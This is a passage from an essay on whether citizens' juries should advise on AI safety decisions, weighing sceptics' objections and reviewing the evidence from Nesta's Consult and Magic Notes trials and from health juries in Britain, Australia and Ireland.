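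Each claimant would then be about 12 times as likely as anyone else to get a seat, so the jury would no longer mirror the population. Suppose the other 20 jurors favour the AI system by 12 votes to 8 and all five claimants oppose it. The jury would reject the system by 13 votes to 12, even though most of the other jurors wanted it. An ordinary lottery might have produced a vote of 15 to 10 in favour, but the minister would not have learned that the people with most to lose unanimously opposed the system. Publishing the two groups' votes separately would show her both the claimants' unanimous opposition and the other jurors' majority support, and she would have to explain why she followed one group and not the other.

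Reserved seats run out quickly. If each affected group needs three seats so that nobody is isolated, eight groups fill 24 of the 25 seats, although some people will belong to more than one group. Lotteries also work badly for people who are on no reliable list, such as undocumented migrants, so organisers would need community groups to find them.

A mixed design would also give the groups other jobs. Civil society organisations could collect reports of harm and help to choose the question. Affected people could testify and sit on the oversight group. A jury with a few reserved seats could reach the verdict, and a standing panel could check a year later whether the institute had kept its promises. This would use the organisations' ability to stay involved over time without letting the best-funded of them decide the outcome. However, many of the people with most at stake could speak but not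 vote, which is some way below the top of Sherry Arnstein's ladder, a 1969 scale of how much power participants really have. Some groups would reasonably refuse to describe their worst experiences to a jury of 25 strangers on those terms.

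## The case for leaving AI safety to experts and elected governments

Sceptics of citizen participation would leave AI safety to specialists who understand the systems and ministers whom voters can remove. They point out that the public is often wrong about technology and that much of the evidence has to stay secret. They also doubt that citizens' juries could keep up with AI, or that unelected jurors should have a special say.

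### Would jurors get the facts wrong?

The public has often misjudged the risks of technology. In 2014, the Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists. Many British parents refused the MMR vaccine after a 1998 paper, since retracted, linked it to autism. Nuclear power frightens people more than coal does, although coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity. AI is newer than any of these and at least as hard to understand.

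A majority vote can be wrong more often than the individual voters. If 25 jurors answer a factual question independently, the majority will be right about 85% of the time when each juror has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 15% of the time when each has a 40% chance. This result goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet.

Defenders of juries reply that jurors hear evidence before they judge. By the same arithmetic, a briefing that raised each juror's chance from 40% to 60% would transform the jury's. The real gain would be smaller, because jurors who hear the same witnesses tend to make the same mistakes. (So do experts who have read the same papers.)

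More evidence won't always resolve disagreement, because ignorance is only one source of it. NatCen cites research showing that political beliefs influence how people judge the risks of nuclear power and genetic engineering. A juror who distrusts energy companies might listen to two days of evidence on reactor design and still oppose the reactor. She may not be making a mistake, because it is reasonable to worry about whether the operator can be trusted.

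A trial of Consult, the UK government's tool for analysing consultation responses, gives some idea of how lay people respond to technical information. According to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), more than half of the 144 participants initially said they were "very concerned" about every listed risk of AI tools in general. They were much less worried about Consult once they knew how it worked. But more than 75% were still concerned that someone might manipulate it with misleading data, even after hearing its developers' plans to address this. One participant said it sounded like "something they haven't got to grips with". The developers replied that they were working with academics on the problem and would have people attack the tool to find its weaknesses.

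The participants may have misjudged how serious the manipulation risk was, but they could evidently tell a convincing answer from a vague one. Health juries have a longer record of handling technical evidence.

The comparison with vaccines also has a limit. Scientists agree about the MMR vaccine, so a jury that rejected it would be wrong. Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so there is no settled answer for a jury to get wrong or a minister to follow. A sceptic can fairly say that if the experts can't work out the odds, members of the public won't either. That is a good reason not to ask a jury to estimate the odds, but somebody still has to decide how cautious to be while the experts disagree.

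### Can a jury work without the secrets?

A tester who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent may get usable instructions, and cyber tests can reveal unfixed software flaws. A company that lends AISI an unreleased model doesn't want rivals to learn what it can do, and can refuse to lend the next one. Each additional person who reads the test results increases the risk of a leak. If each of 24 jurors had a 1% chance of leaking something, there would be a 21% chance that at least one of them did.

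One solution is to give jurors a redacted briefing. They might learn that a model helped untrained people complete six of the ten steps towards a weapon, and that two of three specialists found this alarming, without learning what the steps were. AISI already publishes some figures of this kind, such as the success rates in its self-replication tests.

But AISI would probably choose what to redact, and it could hide an embarrassing failure by calling it a security matter. British courts partly solve a similar problem in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. A jury could have a similar advocate, independent of AISI, who reads the whole file and tells the jurors whether the redacted version is fair, though they would have to trust her judgment.

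Members of a citizens' jury could see more secret material if they were vetted. Criminal courts have occasionally trusted randomly chosen people with secrets. In 2014, for example, jurors at the Old Bailey heard much of the terrorism case against Erol Incedal behind closed doors. But full security clearance is slow, and it would distort the sample. It normally requires several years' residence in Britain, which rules out recent immigrants. People who distrust the security services may also refuse to let officials look through their finances, which would leave the jury more trusting than the public.

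The easiest solution is to give juries questions they can answer without secret material. For example, a jury can set a risk threshold without knowing how anyone would cause a disaster.

Secrecy causes the most trouble when the question is about a particular past decision. If AISI withheld a result because publishing it would have exposed a hospital to attack, a redacted briefing might leave out the fact that justified withholding it. A few vetted people, or a parliamentary committee with access to secret material, like the Intelligence and Security Committee, would be better placed to review such a decision.

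However, secrecy is also a problem for the sceptics' own solution. Voters can't see classified test results either, so they can't easily punish a minister who ignored them, and elections become a weaker check on AISI as it has to keep more secret.

### Can public deliberation keep up with AI?

A jury takes weeks to set up, while the US government gets a head start of at most 30 days on testing a new model. By the time a conventional jury reported on the model, the developer might have released it and started training the next one.

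Nesta's trials of Consult and Magic Notes used a much quicker method, the AI Social Readiness process. An independent expert checks the tool against a standard list of risks, using information from the developer. Nesta then turns the findings into short videos. Groups of about eight people watch the videos, discuss them with a facilitator and answer the same questions on tablets. Participants start with AI in general, then learn about the public service and the tool, weigh its benefits and risks, and choose the safeguards that matter most to them. Nesta summarises the answers in a label and publishes them with a reply from the developer.

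The session takes about three and a half hours. For Consult, Nesta ran all 18 workshops between 27 May and 13 June 2025 and published the results in July. Even with the extra time for preparation, this is far quicker than an assembly.

The speed leaves little time for deliberation. Each session had nine discussions of 5 to 12 minutes, or between 45 minutes and an hour and 48 minutes in total. A recruitment agency found the participants, who received £70 or £90 each. Nesta describes them as broadly reflective of the UK public, but a quarter came from the North East of England, which has about 4% of the UK's population, and only 3% came from the much larger South East. This is probably because the in-person sessions were in London, Manchester and Newcastle.

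Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* describes the second trial, on Magic Notes, in which 101 members of the public and 36 people receiving social care took part. The table compares the public's answers with those for Consult, from Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*

| After the discussions | Consult | Magic Notes |
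|---|---|---|
| Felt positive about the tool's use in public services | 60% | 83% |
| Were comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 72% |
| Thought the benefits outweighed the risks | 45% | 74% |
| Thought the tool would benefit the service | 67% | 86% |

The difference between the columns is mildly reassuring, because both tools would have scored highly if the process simply produced approval. Fewer than half the participants were comfortable with the risks of Consult, which the government had built itself.

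Taking part also seems to have changed people's attitudes. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness*, a directory entry on the Consult trial, reports that comfort with AI in public services rose by 12%, trust that the public sector will use it responsibly by 11%, and belief that this use will benefit society by 16%. Nesta's own report confirms that trust rose by 11 percentage points, from 34% to 45% of participants. It gives no before-and-after figures for comfort or expected benefit, so those two rises are less certain. In the Magic Notes trial, trust rose from 46% to 58%.

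A sceptic might question whether greater trust in the public sector is a good result, because the public-sector developers helped to check the video scripts for accuracy and balance. Nesta's project page also lists staff from both developers on its advisory group. Viewers' trust may have risen because the film informed them, or because it promoted the tools, and Nesta had no comparison group that saw a more critical film. However, the funder, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, so it had no obvious interest in making the tools look good.

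The process was fast, but in the second case it still came too late, because more than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes. Several groups told Nesta that the discussion should have come first. A label can also go out of date, and Nesta would want a new assessment if Magic Notes began recommending who should receive care or stopped requiring social workers to approve its summaries. If AISI assessed a model this way, and the model changed significantly every three months while each assessment took two, every label would be current for only one month in three.

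AISI would also face a harder task than Nesta did. Magic Notes has one main job, and people can picture it going wrong. A leading general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and three and a half hours isn't long to spend on cyberattacks alone.

### The Waves trial in Camden

The think tank Demos has been trying to use technology to involve more people in deliberation. Its Waves project, a €1 million trial funded by Google's philanthropic arm, began in the London borough of Camden, which asked residents about adult social care.

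Waves alternates between consulting a large group and a small one. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, over 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care. Demos then randomly selected 41 of them to reflect Camden's population, and this smaller group discussed the priorities in three online sessions. The wider public commented on the group's ideas, and the group then met again to reach its conclusions.

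Part of the discussion had no human facilitator. Software prompted people who hadn't spoken, and the organisers frequently changed the groups. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views in these sessions. But Demos also heard silences, and some people found even 10 to 15 minutes too long. One participant noticed two others who hardly spoke and seemed nervous. If groups can run themselves, an organiser could hold hundreds of discussions at once without hiring a facilitator for each, though quiet people might be left out.

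Waves isn't a good answer to the speed objection, because the Camden project took nearly six months, from 22 September 2025 to 11 March 2026, according to Camden Council. It reached far more people than a jury would, but only about 0.6% of the borough's residents, and the 41 people came from those who had already chosen to take part.

A better answer is to ask people about things that change slowly. A jury's view on how much worse a rare disaster is than a frequent accident doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new model, so specialists could apply it to later models too. AISI could also keep a trained panel ready to meet at a few days' notice, although lobbyists would then know which people to approach.

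Elected governments aren't fast either. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, after ChatGPT had been released. So the objection that juries are too slow supports giving officials some freedom to act in an emergency, but it doesn't favour parliaments over juries.

### Letting software read the answers

Software can save a lot of time when thousands of people respond to a consultation. One tool, Consult, finds themes in the responses, and officials decide which themes to use. Its developers told Nesta that using OpenAI's model to analyse one recent consultation cost less than £240. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation that worked with the OECD to study 50 uses of AI in public participation, reports that a tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a consultation in Cambridge, England, in 2024.

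Software that sorts text is of limited help to juries during their meetings, because twenty-four jurors don't produce much text and they spend most of their time learning and arguing, which software can't do for them. It could be more useful before the jury meets, by sorting several thousand public comments into a list of issues for jurors to consider.

However, such a list may be misleading. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries tend to lose unusual opinions and make people sound more united than they are. In one of his examples, 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on a particular immigrant neighbourhood. The software might file their worry under "community impact", so the summary would not mention the neighbourhood.

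Ordinary accuracy checks could miss this. If the software misread half of those 200 comments and got everything else right, it would be 99% accurate. An official who checked a random sample of 200 from the full set would have a 13% chance of finding no errors, and finding one or two might not worry her, even though half of the minority's complaints had been lost. It would be better to check the rarest concerns separately and let people see how the software classified their own comments. Weinberg recommends disqualifying any tool that protects dissenting views less well than human analysts do.

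Participants in Nesta's Consult trial noticed several of these problems. They wondered whether the tool would correctly interpret slang, sarcasm and strong emotion, and wanted officials to check more responses by hand when the subject was sensitive. Many groups were also uncomfortable that the model came from an American company. This worry would be stronger in a consultation on AI safety, because an AI company's model would summarise complaints about AI companies. The developers say they can replace the model and have tested others.

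### Nobody can vote a juror out

Voters can remove a minister who allows the release of a dangerous model, but jurors who advised her to allow it face no such consequence, and most people will never know their names. An advisory jury could even weaken the minister's accountability by letting her blame the jury for her decision.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He thinks wider participation isn't needed to make AI legitimate, duplicates institutions democracies already have, and uses up resources, which can itself create injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted, because the public would overlook some problems and create new ones, and the wrong remedy for the injustices that inspire calls for it. He would prefer to make the existing administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

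Duplication is the objection that deserves the most attention. Britain already has a Parliament, courts and regulators, and it would be odd to build a new institution because nobody had used these properly. But they have had limited success in overseeing AISI, which took almost two months to answer a request from a Commons committee. Ministers also narrowed AISI's remit by announcement, without citing any evidence of what the public wanted. Better parliamentary scrutiny might fix some of this, and a citizens' jury would give MPs more to scrutinise if a minister had to answer its recommendations in Parliament.

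Himmelreich's first point seems weaker when applied to the risks that AISI studies. Decisions about how much danger everyone should live with normally need public approval, unlike a company's choice of colour for its app. His worry about the time participation takes depends on how many people take part. Asking the whole country to attend meetings about AI would be a very poor use of people's time, but a jury of 24 people meeting for four days takes only 96 person-days.

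Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "democratising". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish democratic control of AI from wider access to it, and point out that the two can conflict. For example, the public might decide to restrict access to an AI tool for discovering drugs because it could also help someone discover poisons. They add that democratising AI isn't good in itself, and that its value depends on the interests and values of the people it affects. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend the idea more strongly and reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions.

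The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against giving juries the power to decide in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She supports public deliberation, but she thinks that letting a mini-public decide bypasses it. Suppose 70% of the public opposes releasing a certain kind of model, and a jury that began with the same views votes 18 to 6 in favour of release after four days of evidence. The jury was supposed to speak for the public because it resembled the public, but their views on this question now differ. If the government follows the jury, it asks most citizens to defer blindly to people whose reasoning they took no part in. If a jury always agreed with the polls, however, paying for one would be hard to justify.

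This is a serious problem for assemblies with binding powers, such as the one Pull the Plug wants, but less so for an advisory jury. Lafont herself accepts that mini-publics can be useful when they prompt public debate rather than settle it, for instance by showing people that informed citizens have reached an unexpected conclusion.

Defenders of deliberation also reply that everyone has to defer to somebody. Most people will never read a safety evaluation, so they rely on ministers, journalists or scientists, all of whom may have careers at stake. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued in 2012 that citizens could reasonably treat a mini-public, such as a citizens' jury, as a trusted source of information because its members are people like them who have had time to study the question. This trust needn't be blind if the jury publishes its reasons and votes, including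 the minority's.

Elections are a crude way to control AI safety. A British voter gets one vote every few years to cover tax, hospitals, schools and everything else, and can't use it to tell AISI to raise the alarm at a lower level of risk. The public also seems reluctant to leave AI to experts. In a poll of 2,050 UK adults commissioned by Nesta, 52% wanted the public consulted before the public sector introduces AI, and only 20% wanted to leave the decision to experts. The poll wasn't about AISI, and people who want to be consulted don't necessarily want juries chosen by lottery. But anyone who objects to juries on democratic grounds has to explain why most people's wish to be consulted shouldn't count.

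A citizens' jury can advise without making the final decision, as it does in the US state of Oregon. In the state's Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel of randomly selected voters studies a proposed law for several days and writes a page of findings, with arguments for and against. The state prints the page in the pamphlet it sends to every voter before the referendum. Britain rarely holds referendums, but a jury on AI could write a similar page for MPs before they vote on a law. The MPs would still have to answer for the result at the next election.

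## What health citizens' juries have found about AI and data

Citizens' juries on health are the best test of whether lay people can follow technical evidence about AI, which sceptics doubt. Since 2019, researchers and patient groups in Britain, Australia and Ireland have asked these juries when a hospital should rely on an AI system and what the government may do with patients' records. The jurors had to understand an unfamiliar technology quickly and decide what to do about it, though they didn't have to consider engineered viruses or models that cheat in their tests.

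### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

More accurate AI systems may be harder to explain. An expert system follows rules that people wrote, so anyone can trace how it reached an answer. A deep learning system, which finds its own patterns in a huge number of examples, is often more accurate, but even its makers can't say exactly why it made a particular decision.

In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, was preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the ICO wanted to find out what people expect to know about such decisions. It and a patient safety research centre in Greater Manchester therefore paid for two citizens' juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in consecutive weeks from 18 February to 1 March. The Jefferson Center,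 an American organisation that runs such juries, designed and led them with a British social enterprise called Citizens' Juries.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the results. The two juries each had 18 members and lasted five days. Both considered whether an AI system's decisions should have to be explainable if this makes them wrong more often.

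The organisers advertised for jurors on a job website and, in Coventry, on a volunteering website too, rather than sending letters to random addresses. They picked 36 of the 451 applicants to roughly match the population of England on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the jurors' attitudes to automation with those in a national survey, and interviewed them by phone to rule out experts and anyone with a stake in the result. Each juror received £500, plus £25 for expenses.

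Both juries heard the same presentations. Some witnesses argued for a position and others gave a neutral account. A panel of three independent people checked all the materials for bias. On the third and fourth days, the jurors considered four situations in which an AI system might make a decision. For each situation, they met in small groups to compare three imaginary systems, then voted anonymously for the one they preferred. The table gives the combined votes of the 36 jurors.

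| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Worse than a human expert | Equal to a human expert | Better than a human expert |
| Explanation | Full | Partial | None |
| Votes for diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Votes for matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Votes for shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Votes for deciding whether to prosecute or rehabilitate an offender | 15 | 13 | 8 |

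The jurors' votes clearly depended on what the AI would be used for. System C got 33 votes for kidneys and only 8 for criminal justice, so at least 25 of the 36 jurors must have chosen it for the first but not the second. The two juries voted in much the same way except on recruitment, where Manchester split equally among the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B.

Thirteen jurors said it was at least fairly important for a kidney patient to get an explanation, but only three voted for a system that could provide one. At least ten therefore valued an explanation but wanted a better match more.

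### Why medicine was different

Jurors thought a more accurate system would save stroke patients' lives and waste fewer kidneys. An explanation of its decisions seemed to offer stroke and kidney patients much less. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but not how the balls came out. A juror in Coventry said that most stroke patients don't ask how doctors made the diagnosis.

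An explanation is more useful to a rejected job applicant. She can get a qualification if the system rejected her for lacking it, or complain if it misread her CV. Jurors said much the same about offenders, who might learn from an explanation what they needed to change.

Accuracy also mattered less to jurors in the jobs scenario, because they didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job. They were suspicious of the data too. A system that learns from a company's past decisions may pick up the prejudices of the people who made them, and an explanation makes those prejudices easier to find.

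Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose system A correctly diagnoses 80% of stroke patients and system C correctly diagnoses 95%. Choosing A for its explanations would mean 150 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Now suppose the same figures apply to job applicants, but a decision counts as "correct" if it matches what the company's managers would have decided. If the managers favour men, some of system C's 150 extra "correct" decisions count as correct only because C reproduces that prejudice more accurately than A does.

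Some jurors disagreed, saying that people are biased too and that system C could remove the prejudices of individual police officers. Others wanted the most accurate system because it would be best at spotting who was likely to reoffend.

Some of the jurors' reasoning was technically good. They noticed that data on kidney transplants come only from people well enough to have one, so a system might learn little about sicker patients who could also benefit. Statisticians call this selection bias, which is easy to miss. Other comments were weaker. One juror seems to have thought system A was as accurate as a human at judging offenders, although the organisers had described it as less accurate than a human expert.

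The comparison between medicine and the other scenarios wasn't entirely fair. The witnesses on medicine included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. On jobs and crime, jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Hearing from a patient whose life depended on a good match may well have made accuracy seem more urgent. Also, 32 of the 36 jurors came from the job website, so many of them were probably looking for work and had more reason than most people to want to know why an employer had turned them down.

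The organisers chose the levels of accuracy to give jurors a clear choice, not to describe real products, so the 31 votes for system C do not show support for every unexplained AI in a hospital. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that a simple system is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one, in which case patients can have an explanation with little or no loss of accuracy. The preference for accuracy is also a value judgement, so later testing could not prove it right or wrong.

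Specialists might not have guessed that most of these jurors would trade explanations for accuracy. In a survey of 170 doctors that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred AI that could explain itself, though nobody asked them to give up any accuracy for it. Doctors may have to answer for a machine's mistakes, so they have their own reasons to want explanations. If they had designed a rule on behalf of patients, they might have insisted on explanations.

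The ICO's interim report with the Alan Turing Institute, *Project ExplAIn* (2019), drew on the two juries and on discussions with industry. The strongest message of the research was the importance of context, according to Wired-Gov's *ICO launch explainable AI interim report*. Later guidance from the ICO and the Turing likewise tells organisations to consider context when they explain a decision.

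### The Australian jury on diagnosis

In 2023 an Australian jury considered in what circumstances, if any, the country's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. This task was more open than that of the British jurors, who chose between systems that others had described. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) presents the jury as the first nationally representative exercise of its kind.

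This jury did use a lottery. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for mini-publics, wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households. Only 109 eligible people volunteered, or 1.8%, and an algorithm drew from them a group similar to the population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Thirty people started and 28 finished, because two fell ill before the meeting in Sydney. Each juror received 1,015 Australian dollars plus travel, meals and accommodation, and the organisers lent computers to people who needed them.

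The organisers excluded clinicians, people who worked on AI, and anyone who couldn't take part in a group discussion in English. The language rule made discussion practical, but it kept out some of the people with the most reason to worry about a system built for the majority.

The jury lasted 18 days, 15 of them online. Jurors read a handbook and four case studies, and watched four talks of 10 to 15 minutes on how AI works, how doctors currently diagnose disease, and the benefits and risks of AI in health care. They also practised asking critical questions and learned about common errors in reasoning. The speakers answered jurors' questions online. After ten days, the jurors listed what they still didn't know, and the researchers looked for material to fill the gaps. Every juror put in at least six hours at this stage, and most put in far more.

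They then spent about 18 hours together over three days in Sydney. They questioned the speakers in person, discussed benefits, harms and bias, and drafted recommendations in groups of four to seven. The whole jury revised the drafts, and a recommendation needed 24 votes to go into the report.

All four speakers and the lead facilitator were authors of the study. The speakers reviewed one another's talks, but this is a weaker safeguard than an oversight group whose members have opposing interests. The jury still met 67 of 77 criteria in a later assessment, published in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026).

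The jury made 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimously. It had no wish to keep AI out of hospitals, and in fact thought that access to it should be a right of all Australians. But it set demanding conditions:

- On oversight, it wanted a national charter for AI in health, managed by an independent body whose chair has no ties to the health system or to investors. It also wanted compulsory reporting of bad outcomes and misuse, and training for staff before they use a system.
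- On fairness, it wanted developers to train systems on data that reflect Australia's diversity. Patients should be able to refuse AI and to get an explanation of their care in simple language.
- On evidence, it wanted developers to tell the regulator about a system's purpose, training data and flaws. Independent researchers should check the developers' claims in conditions like those of a real clinic, and evaluation should continue once a system is in use.

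The jurors also wanted the health system to consider free and open-source software, and a fully funded education programme so that the public could hold regulators to account.

In one of the few disagreements, a juror objected to making diverse datasets compulsory. The juror shared the other 27 jurors' goal but argued that a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better. This can be true, because a system trained only on one group's scans may read that group's scans better than a system trained on everyone's.

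One of the most precise conditions is that a system must "perform equal to or better than current standard health care practice". Even this leaves specialists a lot to decide. Suppose doctors are right 90% of the time for every group of patients. A new system is right 92% of the time for most people but only 70% of the time for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, who are about 3% of the population. Its overall accuracy is 91.3%, so it meets the condition on average despite being far less accurate than doctors for one group. The jury's demands on fairness would count against such a system, but the jury didn't specify whether a hospital should reject it or use it only for other patients.

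The Australian jury's interest in openness need not conflict with the British jurors' preference for accuracy over explanation. The Australians mostly asked for evidence about a system as a whole, while the British jurors considered whether a patient needs reasons for a single decision. A patient might be content not to know why a computer matched her with a particular kidney, provided that somebody independent has checked that its matches are usually good.

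Carter and colleagues acknowledge that many of the jury's recommendations went beyond the evidence it was given. The talks and case studies were about screening and diagnosis, but the jury often wrote about health care in general. Different cases might have led it to different conclusions.

It is also unclear who was supposed to act on the jury's recommendations. The University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?* reports that Stacy Carter, who led the study, hopes decision-makers will pay attention. An editorial in the journal that published the study, *Artificial intelligence in health care*, called the jury helpful but argued that its real value would depend on somebody carrying out the recommendations.

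### Newer juries, and the demand for a human

An Irish jury of 24 people, representative of the population, met between September and December 2024 to discuss AI in health care. IPPOSI, a body that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, organised it. The jury believed AI should always work alongside humans, and its 25 recommendations included strong legislation and regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). IrishHealthPro, a health news site, adds that the jurors wanted a national campaign to explain how the health system uses AI and patients' data. They also asked for a national strategy on AI in health care by the first quarter of 2026.

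*Let's talk AI* (Waind, Porter and Kashef, 2026) describes a pilot held in late 2025 with 22 people in England who knew little about AI. Over three workshops, they discussed AI in "trusted research environments", secure systems in which approved researchers analyse sensitive records. The existing safeguards reassured them about their own privacy, but they still feared that someone would misuse the data or the AI. They thought AI should remain a tool and not make decisions. The organisers planned a larger, UK-wide version for 2026.

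In the 2019 juries, large majorities chose an automated system for stroke and kidney patients, which seems to conflict with these findings. But those jurors had to pick one of three automated systems and couldn't vote for a doctor who uses AI as an adviser. They still saw giving kidney patients the news and answering their questions as part of a doctor's job.

The Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a British charity, ran juries on AI in similar settings. Jurors worried that AI in health lacked the emotional depth to treat a patient as a whole person, according to the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*. They wanted human oversight of every AI decision in police stop-and-search, and feared that nobody would be able to explain the choice of candidates in recruitment.

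These verdicts are compatible if people want the best possible diagnosis and a human to deliver it, but they conflict if the human makes the diagnosis worse. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time by itself, but 92% of the time when doctors can overrule it. Keeping a doctor in charge would then mean 30 fewer correct diagnoses for every 1,000 patients. The Irish jurors' principle suggests that they would accept this, and the 2019 jurors' votes suggest that they might not, but neither group had to make that choice.

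Attitudes to AI also vary between medical uses. Data into Action's *Public and Patient Perspectives on Non-Traditional Health Data Uses* (2025) cites a UK survey in which people strongly supported AI for diagnosing cancer, but 63% were concerned about mental health chatbots, mainly because of misleading advice and the loss of human contact. A jury's verdict on AI for cancer diagnosis would therefore be a poor guide to its view of these chatbots.

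Data into Action, a programme that uses NHS records to improve care in Cheshire and Merseyside, helped convene a residents' assembly in the Liverpool City Region in March 2025. Fifty-nine residents met for four days in person, with two shorter sessions online or by phone, to write principles for a charter on data and AI. The organisers formalised the charter that July. Another 32 residents discussed companies' use of health data in two-hour sessions. Across both exercises, residents cautiously supported AI and companies' use of their data if the public clearly benefited, but they did not accept insurers or social media companies using it.

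The shorter sessions are weaker evidence of support, because the organisers asked people to assume that companies would get access. Participants could say which companies should come first, but they did not vote on whether any should get access.

### Patients' records in the pandemic

Other juries have considered what the government may do with health data in an emergency. In March 2020, the government set aside the usual duty of confidentiality in England and Wales so that organisations could share patients' information to respond to Covid. It hardly consulted the public first, and the arrangement lasted until June 2022.

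A year into the pandemic, three citizens' juries judged three schemes that relied on it. Laverty, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *The power and promise of transparency*, describe them:

- The NHS added details to the Summary Care Record, a digest of GP notes that other health workers can see. It did this for more than 50 million people without asking for their explicit consent.
- NHS England built the COVID-19 Data Store, a central collection of patient data that used software from several companies, including the American firm Palantir.
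- The University of Oxford and its partners created OpenSAFELY, a tool for pandemic research on GP records.

The juries met online between March and May 2021. One drew its members from all over England, one from Greater Manchester, where Covid restrictions had been relatively tight, and one from Sussex, where they had been lighter. The 54 jurors each sat for 36 hours over eight days and received £480. The research body NIHR ARC-GM funded two of the juries, and the NHS's digital department and the National Data Guardian's office funded the third. Two university researchers at a time watched the small-group discussions, so there is an unusually good record of what jurors said as well as how they voted.

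The jurors largely supported the schemes in their votes. But none thought the schemes should continue indefinitely without independent scrutiny, and many were unhappy with how the government had introduced them.

The jurors wanted to know which companies held the data and where, which is what officials usually mean by transparency. They also wanted ministers to reveal their political reasons for collecting it. They asked who had the right to call the situation an emergency, who would gain from it, and who would decide that it was over. Some suspected that the government had used the crisis to hurry through changes it already wanted. They had some grounds for this, because officials had struggled before the pandemic to carry out plans to extend the Summary Care Record. Jurors also wondered why ministers hadn't announced the changes in their daily televised briefings on the latest figures.

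The timing probably made the jurors more suspicious. While they were meeting, newspapers were reporting that senior politicians had broken the lockdown rules, and a jury in a calmer year might have trusted ministers more. But more information about how the schemes saved lives wouldn't have satisfied these jurors, because they already accepted the benefits but doubted the motives of the people in charge.

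Some jurors also found it awkward to object. The government had presented data sharing as a way to protect vulnerable people, so anyone with doubts risked looking selfish. A few Sussex jurors feared being taken for conspiracy theorists. A jury on AI could have the same difficulty if one side claims to be preventing a catastrophe, and its facilitators would need to make it easier for jurors to disagree.

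Separate juries on the use of data in pandemics reached similar conclusions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022) lists seven principles, starting with transparency and accountability. However, the institute based these partly on an expert's "wheel of good governance", which she had shown the jurors to guide their discussions. The agreement between the two sets of juries is therefore less striking than if the jurors had arrived at these ideas by themselves.

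NIHR ARC-GM reports that one group at a later workshop on the 2021 juries said the government needed a stronger commitment to telling people about such schemes, and more imaginative ways of doing it. The workshop had asked how to improve a draft government strategy on health data, so the juries at least contributed to a policy discussion.

### Did the evidence change anyone's mind?

The juries on accuracy and explanation don't show conclusively whether hearing witnesses changed jurors' opinions. Before selection, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with leaving more decisions entirely to automated systems. Thirty-three jurors later chose system C for kidneys, so at least 20 of those 23 did.

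This apparent shift doesn't necessarily mean that jurors changed their minds, because someone can dislike automation and still want the most accurate system if there has to be one. Van der Veer and colleagues don't report a vote on the four scenarios before jurors heard the evidence, so their results don't show how many would have chosen system C at the start.

Earlier British juries on access to health records are more helpful, because jurors voted anonymously before, during and after deliberating. Digital Health's *Citizens' juries back opt-out for health data* quotes Malcolm Oswald of the University of Manchester, who said many of the sceptics moved towards sharing data, with proper controls, when it was in the public interest. The Jefferson Center reported that 33 of the 34 jurors ended up supporting the use of records to improve patient care for the public.

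The jurors evidently did more than repeat their first opinions. The shift among sceptics is more impressive than the 33 votes, though, because few people would vote against improving patient care. A university centre for health informatics also helped to set up the juries, and its researchers had reason to hope that people would agree to share their data.

Two juries in Manchester and York considered whether companies should be able to use health data. Their 36 members ended up more positive than negative about it, although opinions varied, according to Data into Action. They thought commercial use was acceptable if it benefited the public.

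### The juries compared

The main exercises differed a lot in how they chose people, how long they met and what they asked.

| Exercise | Members | Time | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester and Coventry, 2019 | 36 in two juries, from adverts | Five days each | Should AI explain itself if this makes it less accurate? | Usually not in medicine, but more often in hiring and criminal justice |
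| England, 2021 | 54 in three juries | 36 hours each, online | Were three pandemic data schemes justified, and how long should they last? | Largely justified, but not indefinitely without independent scrutiny |
| Australia, 2023 | 30 by lottery, of whom 28 finished | 15 days online and three in person | When should health systems use AI to detect or diagnose disease? | When it is independently overseen, fair and at least as good as current care |
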